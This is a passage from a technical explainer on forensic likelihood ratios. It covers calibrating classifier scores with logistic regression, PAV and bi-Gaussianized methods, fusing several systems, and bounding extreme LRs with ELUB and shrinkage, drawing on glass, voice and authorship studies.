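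Researchers still disagree about what a score-based LR should be compared with. Defenders of scores say that the score is the evidence, and that measuring something else, such as width instead of length, would also change the LR. Morrison replies that a score is a summary that discards information the laboratory already has, rather than another property of the object, and that the right benchmark is therefore an LR that uses all of that information. Vergeer holds that there is no single true LR, and that the practical question is whether the fact-finder does better with the system than without it.

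The proofs support scores on Vergeer's question, but they do not justify leaving out typicality when the laboratory could include it. An expert who sees that the glass is ordinary knows that 7.8 is too high. Boonstra and colleagues say that evaluators should consider whether the full data would lower the LR, and must not calculate several LRs and report the most discriminating. They concede that some heavily reduced scores perform badly and may not be suitable for court. Vergeer adds that feature-based systems can also be biased against particular suspects, through the choice of features or a poorly fitting model, and that this bias is harder to see. Feature-based systems should therefore be tested carefully, but a laboratory that can see the bias in its score should still correct it.

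### Fitting the two-level model to glass

Laboratories do not simply choose the top-ranked system, because it can perform poorly on real glass data. The two-level model assumes normal distributions, and with 18 elements it needs 18 averages and 342 variances and covariances. On glass data this has produced LRs so badly calibrated that Cllr was about 1, no better than always reporting an LR of 1. Transforming the measurements to bring their distribution closer to normal reduced Cllr to 0.15 on casework glass from Germany's federal police.

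*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) keeps the two-level model but fits it differently. The usual method chooses the averages and variances that make the measurements most probable, but these values may not give good LRs if the distributions are not normal. Vergeer instead trained the model as a neural network, adjusting its values step by step to lower Cllr on pairs of known origin.

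The data came from 1,053 glass sources in casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. A laser vaporised specks of each source, and a mass spectrometer measured the elements in them. Vergeer used two measurements per source and split the sources into three sets of 351, for training, validation and testing. Because the results depended heavily on which sources were in the test set, Vergeer repeated the split 21 times and averaged the results.

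Training the standard model in this way gave a Cllr of 0.22 on the test data. Several changes reduced it to 0.034. One let the crime-scene and reference measurements have different variances. Another let the variation within a source differ from window to window and averaged over the uncertainty about that variation. If a model underestimates the variation, two fragments of one window can look too different to belong together, and the LR becomes far too small. Averaging made such errors less extreme.

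| System | Glass data | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, reshaped measurements | German federal police | 0.15 |
| Feature-based, best neural network | Netherlands Forensic Institute | 0.034 |
| Two-level model with later calibration | Netherlands Forensic Institute | 0.022 |

Vergeer puts the gain over the German result at about 4.5-fold, but the two systems were tested on different glass, so some of the gain may come from the data. The institute's existing system did about 1.5 times better than the network on the same data. The size of that gap is also uncertain because the ranges for the two averages (0.024 to 0.044 and 0.016 to 0.028) overlap.

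The institute's system fits the two-level model in the usual way, then treats the resulting LRs as scores and uses known cases to convert them into calibrated LRs. The success of this post-hoc calibration suggests that a badly fitting model can rank glass comparisons well even when the sizes of its LRs are wrong. Calibration can correct the sizes, but it cannot recover information that the model lost by fitting badly.

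Calibration also changes what the LR means. The calibrated LR reflects how often the model produces such an output under each hypothesis. It is no longer the model's similarity divided by its typicality, so an expert cannot explain it by pointing to how rare the glass is. Rare glass still raises the output that is calibrated, however, so the objection to scores based only on differences does not apply. Vergeer accepts that any method will do for updating prior odds if its LRs are well calibrated for relevant data.

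The neural network was meant to make this extra step unnecessary, but it has not yet done so. In a typical run, it gave a few pairs of different glass LRs that were much too high. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, its LRs would on average have left the fact-finder worse off than having no evidence. On these results, the calibrated system is the better choice for casework, even though its LRs are harder to explain.

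### When a learned score carries typicality

The argument about typicality concerns comparisons between two items. A classifier that labels single minutes of phone data as driving or sitting has no reference item. It learns directly which records are more common in each class.

A classifier's inputs determine whether it can account for typicality when comparing two items. If it receives only the difference between the items, it cannot distinguish measurements of 100 and 101 from measurements of 130 and 131, however much it is trained. If it receives both items' measurements and is trained on same-source and different-source pairs from the relevant population, it can learn that agreement near 130 is stronger evidence. A perfect classifier of this kind would give the posterior probability of H1 given both sets of measurements. Dividing the corresponding odds by the prior odds in its training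 data would then give the full feature-based LR, which accounts for typicality.

Garton and colleagues tested a random forest that received five measurements from each of two items. After the forest was trained on 10,000 simulated pairs for each hypothesis, its scores gave LRs that largely agreed with the true ones, except that the estimates were too close to 1 when the true LR was very small. The task was easier than most casework because the known source was the same in every pair. The forest had to learn what was typical of that source and of the population, but not how to compare any two sources.

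Many neural networks instead turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the distance between the two embeddings. Training may space the embeddings so that this distance partly reflects rarity, but nothing guarantees this. Vergeer notes that for LR systems based on neural networks, it is unknown how, or even whether, rarity enters the score. One remedy, common in speaker recognition, is to fit the two-level model to the embeddings, which accounts for typicality before the comparison is reduced to a single score.

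A developer can also test for the problem directly by dividing the validation pairs into common and rare items and checking calibration in each group. If LRs of about 8 occur 8 times as often under H1 overall, but only 5 times as often among common items, the score does not fully account for typicality.

Rare items are the hardest to check because there are few of them. If the glass in the example follows a normal distribution, only about 1 window in 370 is 30 or more units from the average, so a training set of 351 windows would contain about one, and a classifier can learn very little about rarity from that. The two-level model still gives an LR of 540, but only by assuming that the distribution stays normal that far from the average. If glass near 131 is three times as common as the normal curve implies, the LR should be about 180.

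## Converting a classifier's score into a likelihood ratio

A classifier has given a minute of phone records a score of 4 for driving, in log odds, but the court needs an LR. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], so 4 corresponds to a probability of 98.2%. The expert converts the score using calibration data, which here are known minutes of driving and sitting that the classifier has also scored. Every conversion method estimates how much more often a score like 4 occurs in driving than in sitting. The methods differ in what they assume about scores between and beyond those in the calibration data.

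### Logistic regression

Most laboratories use logistic regression, which machine-learning researchers also call Platt scaling. It relies on the fact that logarithms turn Bayes' rule into a sum: the log posterior odds are the log LR plus the log prior odds. Logistic regression assumes that the log posterior odds in the calibration data follow a straight line as the score s rises:

ln [P(H1 | s) / P(H2 | s)] = a + b·s

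If the calibration data contain N1 examples of H1 and N2 of H2, their prior odds are N1/N2. Subtracting the log of those odds leaves the log LR:

ln LR = a + b·s − ln(N1/N2)

The software chooses the a and b that make the known labels most probable. Suppose it finds a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 from 200 minutes of driving and 100 of sitting. For a score of 4, the log posterior odds are 0.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.4. Subtracting the log prior odds, ln(200/100) ≈ 0.69, gives a log LR of 1.71, so the LR is about 5.5. An expert who took the raw score as the log posterior odds and divided out the same prior odds would have reported an LR of e⁴ / 2, or about 27.

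The slope of 0.5 accounts for most of that difference. The classifier's log odds are too extreme when the slope is below 1 and too close to zero when it is above 1.

The last term is zero if the program gives the two classes equal weight when it fits the line, as many forensic programs do. An expert who still subtracted ln 2 would report an LR of about 2.8 instead of 5.5.

The straight line is exactly right if the scores under both hypotheses follow normal curves of the same width. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2024) gives the formulas for this case. If the scores average μ1 under H1 and μ2 under H2, with standard deviation σ, the slope is b = (μ1 − μ2) / σ² and the log LR is b × [s − (μ1 + μ2)/2]. With averages of 6 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 4.5 has an LR of 1, a score of 5 has an LR of 4.5 and a score of 6 has an LR of 90. Logistic regression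 fits the line without assuming normal curves, so it tolerates moderate departures from them.

It can fail badly at scores far from the region where the two classes overlap. Morrison applied it to comparisons of glass from 320 sources, where some pairs of different glass had scores near −300. The line gave these pairs a natural log LR of −175, or support for H2 by a factor of about 10⁷⁶. Data from 320 sources cannot justify such a number. Laboratories usually set bounds on the LR as a separate step.

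The scale of the score also matters. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Logistic regression on log odds was one of the three best methods for two classes. Fitting it directly to probabilities, as the popular software library scikit-learn does, made the output of classical models worse. The other two top methods were close relatives of logistic regression. One of them, beta calibration, replaces b·s with separate slopes for ln p and −ln(1 − p), so it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

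Logistic regression needs little data because it has only two parameters, but the expert still has to choose the data. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* describes three ways to build different-author pairs for calibration. The expert can pair texts by other authors with the disputed text, pair them with the suspect's known text, or build pairs only from authors outside the case. These choices can produce systematically different LRs, and there is little evidence about which is best for authorship.

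The same study also tests a correction that needs no calibration set. Its classifier adds up evidence word by word, so it counts a repeated habit each time it appears. The researchers multiply the total by the share of the text's words that occur only once, which shrinks the result for repetitive texts. Across 15 collections of writing, this correction had a lower Cllr than logistic regression in 45% of tests, and its Cllr was within 5% of logistic regression's in more than half of the others. The correction works only for that classifier, and the laboratory still needs known cases to validate the result.

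### Why classifiers are overconfident

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) links the renewed interest in calibration to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which discussed how modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The cause is easiest to see in a classifier flexible enough to sort every training example correctly. Training penalises low probabilities for the right answer. Once every training minute of driving has positive log odds and every training minute of sitting has negative log odds, doubling all the log odds reduces the penalty further. Training therefore keeps pushing the log odds away from zero, even though the classifier gets no better at sorting new minutes.

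*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that a simple classifier with more parameters than it needs is poorly calibrated if training runs to the end, but calibrated if training stops early enough. Boosted trees can have a similar problem. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones, so adding trees keeps pushing the scores of the training examples towards 0 or 1.

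Stopping training early is only a partial remedy. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that calibration and discrimination are best at different points in training. They recommend training for discrimination alone and calibrating afterwards.

Recent tests show that many classifiers are not overconfident. In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues counted how often each method outperformed the others. For image networks, the uncalibrated output did better in less than 20% of its comparisons, and the best calibration method did better in over 80%. For classical models of tabular data, including boosted trees, the figures were about 50% and 60%, so calibration helped little.

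In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers on tabular data. Calibrating scores with logistic regression reduced log loss, the type of penalty on which Cllr is based, in only 49.8% of instances. CatBoost, the boosted-tree program used in McCarthy and colleagues' phone system, seldom improved with any calibration method. Manokhin and Grønhaug caution that setting aside data for calibration left less for training, so the calibration methods may not have caused every decline in performance. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), neural networks and another boosted-tree program, XGBoost, were already well calibrated.

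A laboratory still needs to calibrate its classifier despite these results. Benchmarks usually take training and test data from the same source, whereas a case may involve a different phone or a worse recording. The main CalArena ranking also uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which barely separates extreme errors. If a classifier gives 99% to the wrong hypothesis, the Brier penalty is 0.980, and at 99.99% it is 0.9998. With prior odds of 1, those probabilities correspond to LRs of 99 and 9,999, and the difference could matter a great deal to a defendant.

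### Why the mapping needs fresh scores

Fitting the mapping to a classifier's scores on its own training examples can greatly distort it. Suppose those scores average 6 for driving and −6 for sitting, with a standard deviation of 2. The formula for normal curves gives a slope of 12/4, or 3. For people outside the training data, the averages might be 3 and −3 and the standard deviation 3, which gives a slope of 6/9, or 0.67. A new score of 3 would then have an LR of about 8,100 with the first slope and 7.4 with the second.

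McCarthy and colleagues fitted their mappings on training scores and then tested the LRs on new people. They compared four classifiers, each with three mappings, across all 171 pairs of activities:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Cllr, logistic regression | Cllr, kernel density | Cllr, normal curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.0% | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.546 |
| Random forest | 86.6% | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
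| XGBoost | 86.2% | 0.760 | 0.871 | 0.787 |
| Single decision tree | 83.3% | 1.305 | 1.303 | 1.261 |

The choice of classifier mattered much more than the choice of mapping. XGBoost was more accurate than CatBoost but had a much worse Cllr, and McCarthy and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose a classifier on accuracy alone. However, fitting the mapping on training scores disadvantages the classifiers that memorise most, which may explain part of the gap. The decision tree's result also suggests this, because logistic regression fitted on fresh scores could have flattened the tree's output towards an LR of 1, bringing Cllr close to 1 at worst.

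Cross-fitting provides fresh scores without setting aside a large share of the data. The developer divides the people into five groups, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every person has a score from a classifier trained without them. The developer then fits the mapping to all the scores and trains the final classifier on everyone. The final classifier differs slightly from the five that produced the scores, so the developer still needs separate validation data.

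### Estimating a curve for each hypothesis

Another approach applies the score-based formula directly. The expert estimates the distribution of scores under each hypothesis, then divides the height of the H1 curve at the score s by the height of the H2 curve at s. Each curve is estimated from its own class, so the ratio doesn't depend on how many examples each class has, and there are no prior odds to remove.

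The simplest version fits a normal curve to each set of scores, which takes only an average and a standard deviation. It can give absurd results when one curve is wider than the other. If driving scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and sitting scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the LR rises to about 9 at a score of 4, then falls to 2 at a score of 6 and to 0.02 at a score of 8. A minute with a score of 8 therefore counts as evidence for sitting, even though higher scores are meant to indicate driving, because the wider curve is higher far from both averages.

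Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a normal curve, on every calibration score and averages the bumps, so it doesn't assume that the distribution has a particular shape. The expert must choose the width of the bumps or use a rule of thumb. If they are too narrow, the LR jumps with individual scores, and if they are too wide, the two estimated distributions overlap more than the scores do.

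The weak point is the tail of the H2 distribution, which determines the large LRs. Suppose the highest of 1,000 sitting scores is 5, far above the rest, and each bump has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the driving curve has a height of 0.05 between scores of 5 and 7, the LR is about 63 at a score of 5, 460 at 6 and 190,000 at 7. That increase depends entirely on one sitting minute and the width chosen for its bump.

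Morrison argues that calibration should preserve the ranking of scores, and objects to density estimates because they can give a higher score a lower LR. In one of Morrison's simulations the true LR falls at the highest scores, but Morrison regards this as an artefact of the simulated curves. Practical results support preserving the ranking, since Berta and colleagues found that a tree-based calibrator worked better when they forced it to do so.

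### Pool-adjacent-violators

The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm assumes only that the LR never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration examples by score and assigns 1 to each H1 example and 0 to each H2 example. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and replaces both with the average over all the examples in that block. It repeats this until the values never fall. The proportion of H1 examples in each block then gives the posterior odds, which are divided by N1/N2, the ratio of H1 to H2 examples in the calibration set, to get the LR.

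For example, take five minutes of driving (D) and five of sitting (S), which from the lowest score to the highest run S S D S S D D S D D. PAV produces four blocks:

| Block | Proportion driving | LR |
|---|---|---|
| S S | 0 | 0 |
| D S S | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| D D S | 2/3 | 2 |
| D D | 1 | infinite |

PAV typically produces LRs of zero and infinity at the ends of the scale. It gives an infinite LR to every score above the highest H2 example, however few examples there are. A correction called Laplace's rule of succession makes these LRs finite and nonzero, in effect by adding imaginary examples at the ends of the scale. But the mapping remains flat there, so a score just above the highest H2 example has the same LR as one far above it.

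PAV also follows chance patterns in the calibration data. Morrison drew 100 H1 scores and 4,950 H2 scores from known normal distributions and fitted several methods. PAV had the lowest Cllr on the data used for fitting (0.231, against 0.251 for logistic regression) but the highest on new data (0.220, against 0.213). PAV is therefore risky for converting scores when the data set is small, although laboratories also use it to measure calibration.

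PAV, which machine-learning researchers call isotonic regression, has a weakness in the benchmarks because of its steps. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that PAV slightly increased log loss on average, and in CalArena a version that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the original. Venn–Abers calibration fits PAV twice for each new case, once with the case labelled H1 and once with it labelled H2, producing two probabilities. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it reduced log loss more than any other method they tried, by 14% on average, but in CalArena it barely improved on uncalibrated output for tabular data.

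### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

Morrison's method starts from the distribution of log LRs that a calibrated system should produce. Suppose the log LRs follow normal curves of equal variance σ², centred on +m under H1 and −m under H2. The ratio of the two curves at a log LR of x is e^(2mx/σ²). In a calibrated system this ratio must equal the LR itself, eˣ, so m must be σ²/2, and σ alone determines both curves. A larger σ means better discrimination, with Cllr falling from 0.85 when σ is 1 to 0.09 when σ is 4.

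The expert first calibrates the scores provisionally, with logistic regression or kernel densities, and calculates Cllr. A formula then gives the σ of the ideal system with the same Cllr. Next, the expert pools the H1 and H2 scores, gives each class half of the total weight and ranks them without regard to their labels. Each score receives the log LR that has the same rank in the ideal system:

ln LR = F⁻¹(G(s))

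G(s) is the weighted proportion of calibration scores at or below s, and F⁻¹ gives the log LR at the same point in the ideal system's pooled distribution. If σ is 3, a score in the middle of the ranking has an LR of 1, and a score three-quarters of the way up has an LR of about 90. This mapping always preserves the ranking of the scores, whereas one based on kernel densities may not.

Morrison compared the methods on two simulated and two real data sets. The table gives Cllr on examples that the mapping was not fitted to, with the kernel-density version of the new method:

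| Data | Bi-Gaussianized | Logistic regression | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal normal curves | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| Simulated, one curve skewed and narrower | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Voice recordings, 61 speakers | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| Glass fragments, 320 sources | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The new method has no better Cllr than logistic regression. Morrison argues that when two systems have about the same Cllr, the better one has LRs closer to the ideal distribution, and the new method does better on that criterion. But the method is designed to push LRs towards exactly that distribution, which partly explains the result. A system can also be perfectly calibrated without its log LRs following normal curves, and Morrison acknowledges that normal curves were one option among several.

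The stronger argument for the method is its stability with small samples. Morrison repeated the first simulation with 1,000 calibration sets from 100 sources and another 1,000 from 50 sources. Logistic regression had a slightly lower median Cllr, but its bad results were much more extreme. PAV performed worst. An expert has only one calibration set for a case and can't tell whether it will produce one of these bad results, so avoiding them may be worth a slightly higher median.

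On the glass data, the new method reduced the factor of 10⁷⁶ in favour of H2 to about 468,000, but at the other end of the scale it gave an LR of 10¹⁵ in favour of H1. That LR comes from the ideal curves rather than from counting glass fragments, so this method's LRs need limits too.

### Combining several systems

Laboratories often have more than one score for the same evidence. An expert can convert each score to an LR and multiply the LRs only if the scores are independent. If two systems measure much the same thing, multiplying their LRs counts it twice. For example, if both give an LR of 10 and one is a copy of the other, the combined LR is 10, not 100.

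Logistic regression can allow for this overlap by giving each score its own slope:

ln LR = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ − ln(N1/N2)

Fusion combines and calibrates several scores in one step. The calibration data must contain every score for the same items so that the fit can account for how the scores vary together. For example, if the scores were two copies of the same calibrated log LR, their slopes would add up to 1.

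Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, fused seven systems to compare blog posts by 2,287 authors. Five systems counted stylistic features, such as commas and pairs of neighbouring characters. The other two used neural networks to turn each text into an embedding. The researchers fitted the fusion on texts by authors not used in training or testing.

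The best single system, a word-based neural network, had a Cllr of 0.388. Adding character pairs reduced it to 0.346, and adding a second neural network reduced it to 0.329. The best combination, of five systems, reached 0.325, while all seven together gave 0.329. Comma habits were nearly useless alone, with a Cllr of 0.814, but they were part of the best combination. Ghatpande and colleagues compared all 120 possible combinations on the test results, which makes the best one look slightly better than it is, though several others did almost as well.

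Fusion also made the worst errors smaller. The most misleading LR for two texts by the same author was about 1/32,000 with the style features alone and about 1/250 with the best combination. A system with a good average penalty can still produce an indefensible LR in a particular case. One pair had an LR of 10²⁸, which pointed in the correct direction but which Ghatpande and colleagues call implausible and trace to the style features.

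### More than two hypotheses

An LR compares two hypotheses, but the defence may offer more than one alternative. Suppose the defendant was driving, riding a tram or sitting at home, and a calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives these three activities probabilities of about 66%, 33% and 0.66%. The LR for driving is then 2 against the tram and 100 against sitting at home. With unequal numbers, the expert would divide each probability by its class's share of the calibration data before calculating the LRs.

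No single LR for driving against "not driving" exists until someone decides how probable each alternative is if the defendant was not driving. With weights w₁ for the tram and w₂ for home, which add up to 1, the formula is

LR = P(E | driving) / [w₁ P(E | tram) + w₂ P(E | home)]

| Weight on the tram | Weight on home | LR for driving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 90% | 17 |
| 1% | 99% | 67 |

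These weights are prior probabilities, and they may depend on whether the defendant owned a tram pass or whether trams were running that night. Reporting the two LRs separately is safer because the fact-finder can then apply any weights. An expert who instead trains a classifier on "driving" and "everything else" has already set the weights through the mix of activities in the second class.

Noé and colleagues extend the log LR to any number of hypotheses by replacing the single number with a list of numbers, one fewer than there are hypotheses. Bayes' rule remains a sum, and the evidence stays separate from the prior probabilities. The approach is elegant but would be hard to explain in court. For three hypotheses, two ordinary LRs carry the same information. For example, if the LR is 2 for driving against taking the tram and 100 for driving against being at home, it must be 50 for taking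 the tram against being at home.

More classes also make calibration harder. One common method adjusts the log probabilities of all classes with a full table of slopes and intercepts, which takes 380 parameters for McCarthy and colleagues' 19 activities. Berta and colleagues found that this method barely improved on dividing every log probability by the same number, unless they added a penalty to constrain the parameters. Calibrating each class separately against the rest worked about as well as the best joint method with three classes, but did worse by comparison as the number of classes grew.

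When McCarthy and colleagues put all 19 activities into one system, its penalty was 0.96, on a scale where a useless system scores 1. Merging the activities into five groups, such as transport and stationary, reduced the penalty to 0.78. They recommend systems that compare many activities at once for investigations, when police don't yet know what to ask, and a comparison of two hypotheses for evidence in court.

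### Choosing a method

The first step is to plot the calibration scores for each hypothesis and see where they overlap, how widely each set is spread and where the case's score falls. Morrison suggests that 50 to 100 sources may be enough for the bi-Gaussianized method, depending on how much overfitting the expert will accept. The larger amounts below are rules of thumb.

| Calibration data | Method to try first | What to check |
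|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sources | Logistic regression, or no number at all | Whether removing one source changes the LR greatly |
| 50 to 100 sources, distributions of similar width | Logistic regression on log odds | Whether the case's score lies within the calibration range |
| 50 to 100 sources, skewed or unequal distributions | Bi-Gaussianized calibration | Whether logistic regression gives a similar LR |
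| Several hundred sources, irregular distributions | Kernel densities | Whether the LR ever falls as the score rises |
| Thousands of scores from many sources under each hypothesis | PAV, preferably with smoothed steps | How many examples support the step that contains the case |
| Several scores for each item | Logistic-regression fusion | Whether there are enough sources for the extra slopes |

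Experts can prefer different methods even when they have the same results. In a 2014 simulation by Ali, logistic regression was more accurate than PAV when the score distributions resembled normal curves of equal width. Ali still preferred PAV because its results varied less from sample to sample. Morrison judged that accuracy mattered more, because for some scores even the worst result from logistic regression was better than the best from PAV. Experts should choose the method before calculating the LR for the case, when nobody knows which side the choice will help.

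## Limiting the likelihood ratio to what the data support

All the conversion methods can produce LRs far larger than the calibration data justify, such as the 10⁷⁶ that logistic regression gave for some pairs of glass. An expert therefore needs a rule, set before anyone knows the score in the case, for the largest LR to report.

A score can have a very large LR only if it is rare under H2. Suppose 20% of driving minutes score between 5 and 6, and the LR there is 1,000. Then only 1 sitting minute in 5,000 scores in that range, and a laboratory with 300 sitting minutes will probably have none. The height of the fitted H2 curve there is then an extrapolation based on the curve's assumed shape. Morrison and Poh add in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that estimates in the tails can change greatly when the sample changes only slightly.

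Extrapolation can be justified if a well-tested theory supports it, but a classifier's score has no theory behind it comparable to the one behind DNA evidence. DNA laboratories report LRs in the billions without having billions of profiles because people inherit the variants at most of the tested places nearly independently, so the laboratory can multiply the variants' frequencies.

### How often a calibrated system can give a large LR when H2 is true

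The limit of one H2 case in a thousand for LRs of 1,000 or more holds for any value k, and follows directly from the definition of calibration. Each value r occurs r times as often under H1 as under H2, and adding this up over all values of k or more gives

P(LR ≥ k | H1) = sum of r × P(LR = r | H2) over all r ≥ k

Every r in the sum is at least k, so the sum is at least k × P(LR ≥ k | H2). Dividing by k gives

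P(LR ≥ k | H2) ≤ P(LR ≥ k | H1) / k ≤ 1/k

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. If only 40% of H1 cases reach an LR of 1,000, the limit for H2 cases drops to 4 in 10,000. By the same argument, a calibrated system gives an LR of 1/k or less in at most 1/k of H1 cases.

Suppose a laboratory tests its system on 300 H2 cases. If the system is calibrated, an LR of 1,000 or more should appear at most 0.3 times on average. Seeing none is therefore what the laboratory should expect, but it would also be unsurprising with a much worse system:

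| True rate of LRs of 1,000 or more under H2 | Expected number in 300 cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |

Finding no LR of 1,000 or more among about 300 H2 cases rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100. If the true rate were 1 in 100 and half of the H1 cases had LRs that high, such LRs would be only 50 times as common under H1 as under H2. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 H2 cases with no such LR among them.

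These figures assume independent cases, so 300 pairs made from only 25 speakers would provide less information.

### Empirical lower and upper bounds

In a 2016 paper, Vergeer and colleagues proposed empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB) to limit how far LRs are extrapolated. The bounds are the most extreme LRs for which a fact-finder would still do better with the system than without it, even if the test had included one more misleading result.

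The calculation starts from the decision rule in the first section. A fact-finder chooses H1 if the LR exceeds a threshold t, which depends on the prior odds and the costs of the two errors. Take as the unit of cost the expected cost of never choosing H1. Always choosing H1 then costs t. Without the system the LR is always 1, so for any t above 1 the fact-finder never chooses H1 and the expected cost is 1. With the system it is

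expected cost = (a + 1) / (N1 + 1) + t × (b + 1) / (N2 + 1)

Here N1 and N2 are the numbers of H1 and H2 test cases, a is the number of H1 cases with an LR of t or less, and b is the number of H2 cases with an LR above t. The added ones represent an extra misleading result under each hypothesis. The laboratory calculates this cost at every LR in its test data, and the upper bound is the highest LR at which the cost is still below 1.

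Suppose the test data are 100 driving minutes and 300 sitting minutes:

| Threshold t | Driving minutes with LR of t or less | Sitting minutes with LR above t | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 160 | 46 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 0 | 4.03 |

The upper bound is 160, so the expert reports any larger LR as 160, whether the system outputs 200 or a million. Without the added ones, the cost at 1,000 would be only 0.70, and the system would seem useful there simply because no sitting minute happened to score that high.

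For thresholds t below 1, a fact-finder without the system always chooses H1, with a loss of t. The lower bound is the lowest t at which using the system gives a smaller loss, and it depends mainly on the number of H1 cases. If 180 of the sitting minutes and none of the driving minutes have an LR of 1/60 or less, the lower bound is about 1/60. The evidence can then support driving by a factor of at most 160, but sitting by a factor of at most 60. Laboratories that compare pairs usually have far fewer H1 pairs than H2 pairs, so the limits may restrict evidence that would clear a suspect more than evidence against one.

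ELUB counts every test result separately, even when many results come from the same people or objects. For glass from 320 sources, the formula treats the 51,040 different-source pairs as separate tests, which makes the upper bound too high. The bounds also depend on test data that resemble the case, and they do not change an LR that falls between them, even if it is badly calibrated.

Morrison and Poh object to the "cliff edge" at the bound. A score just past the bound and one far beyond it get the same LR, although the second should be stronger evidence. ELUB can be defended on the ground that the data may show that the second score is stronger evidence without showing how much stronger.

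The method is used in practice. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* module implements it and adds one misleading LR by default. The institute's *lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds* module implements Invariance Verification, a newer alternative by Alberink and colleagues.

### Shrinking every LR towards 1

Shrinkage moves LRs towards 1 across the whole range, and moves them further when there are fewer data. Morrison and Poh tested two ways to do this.

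The first is Bayesian. Suppose the calibration scores have a mean of 1 under H1 and −1 under H2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the expert treats these figures as exact and uses normal curves, a score of 3 has an LR of e⁶, or about 403. But the figures are only estimates, and averaging over the possible values of the true means and standard deviation turns each normal curve into a t distribution, which has heavier tails. The LR then falls to about 37 with 10 scores under each hypothesis, and to about 280 with 100.

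The second way adds imaginary examples to logistic regression. At each score in the calibration data, the expert adds one example labelled H1 and one labelled H2, both with a small weight, which pulls the fitted line towards an LR of 1. Suppose a score can only be high or low, and 9 of 10 driving minutes and 1 of 10 sitting minutes score high. A high score then has an LR of 9. If the imaginary examples have a total weight of 5, split equally, they add 1.25 driving minutes and 1.25 sitting minutes to the high scores. The LR falls to 10.25 / 2.25, or about 4.6. With ten times as many real examples and the same total weight of imaginary ones, it would be about 8.1.

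Morrison and Poh applied these methods to a case in which the voice on a phone recording belonged to one of two sisters. The sisters cooperated, and each made five recordings on the same phone. The table gives the most extreme result for a recording known to be the elder sister's, and the result for the disputed recording:

| Method | Known recording, support for the elder sister | Disputed recording, support for the younger sister |
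|---|---|---|
| Normal curves, no shrinkage | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bayesian | 4,876 | 2,439 |
| ELUB | 5 | 5 |
| Logistic regression with imaginary examples | 9.6 | 4.6 |

The sisters' recordings did not overlap in score, so the ELUB limit is the number of recordings per sister. Morrison and Poh think that even the Bayesian LRs may be hard to justify with so few recordings. They prefer logistic regression with imaginary examples, which gives LRs about the same size as ELUB's but without an abrupt change in the LR.

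Shrinkage makes the system less accurate on average. The imaginary examples raised Cllr from 0.261 to 0.290 on scores from one voice-comparison system, and from 0.021 to 0.104 on glass. Morrison and Poh concede that a total weight of 5 may have been too high, but they did not rerun the tests with a lower one, because they advise experts to fix the weight before seeing any results. They also note that Cllr does not reflect the benefit of avoiding overstatement. Whether that benefit is worth the loss of accuracy is a value judgement. Shrinkage doesn't always favour the defendant, because it weakens evidence for H2 as well.

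### One number or a range

Limits and shrinkage still produce a single LR. Some experts would add an interval to show how much the LR might change with a different sample. If a 90% interval runs from 100 to 10,000, the expert can report both ends or only the end closer to 1, as "at least 100". Morrison and Poh describe reporting only that end as common for DNA. This practice treats the LR as an estimate of a true value that a large enough sample would reveal.

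The opposing view is that an LR describes what someone knows, so there is no true value to estimate. Slooten and Berger, in *Response paper to “The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty”*, develop this position from an earlier paper titled "The LR does not exist". Suppose a finding is certain under H1, and the expert thinks its frequency under H2 is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The probability of the finding under H2 is then the average of the two, 0.00505, so the LR is 198. This number already includes the expert's uncertainty, and it is much closer to the cautious value of 100 than to 10,000. An expert who then reduced it to 100 would count the same uncertainty twice.

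The arithmetic is correct, but the single number doesn't show how much the LR could change with more research. A second expert who has measured the frequency as 1 in 198 in a huge database would also report 198. More research could move the first expert's LR to 100 or to 10,000 but would barely change the second's. The average also depends on the weights. If the first expert had given the higher frequency a weight of only 10%, the LR would be about 920. A court that hears only "198" can't tell how much the result depended on the choice of weights.

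Morrison and Poh suggest a compromise in which both sides use shrinkage without agreeing on what a probability is. Experts would still measure how much the LRs vary between samples, but only to decide whether the system is good enough for casework, not to reduce the LR a second time.

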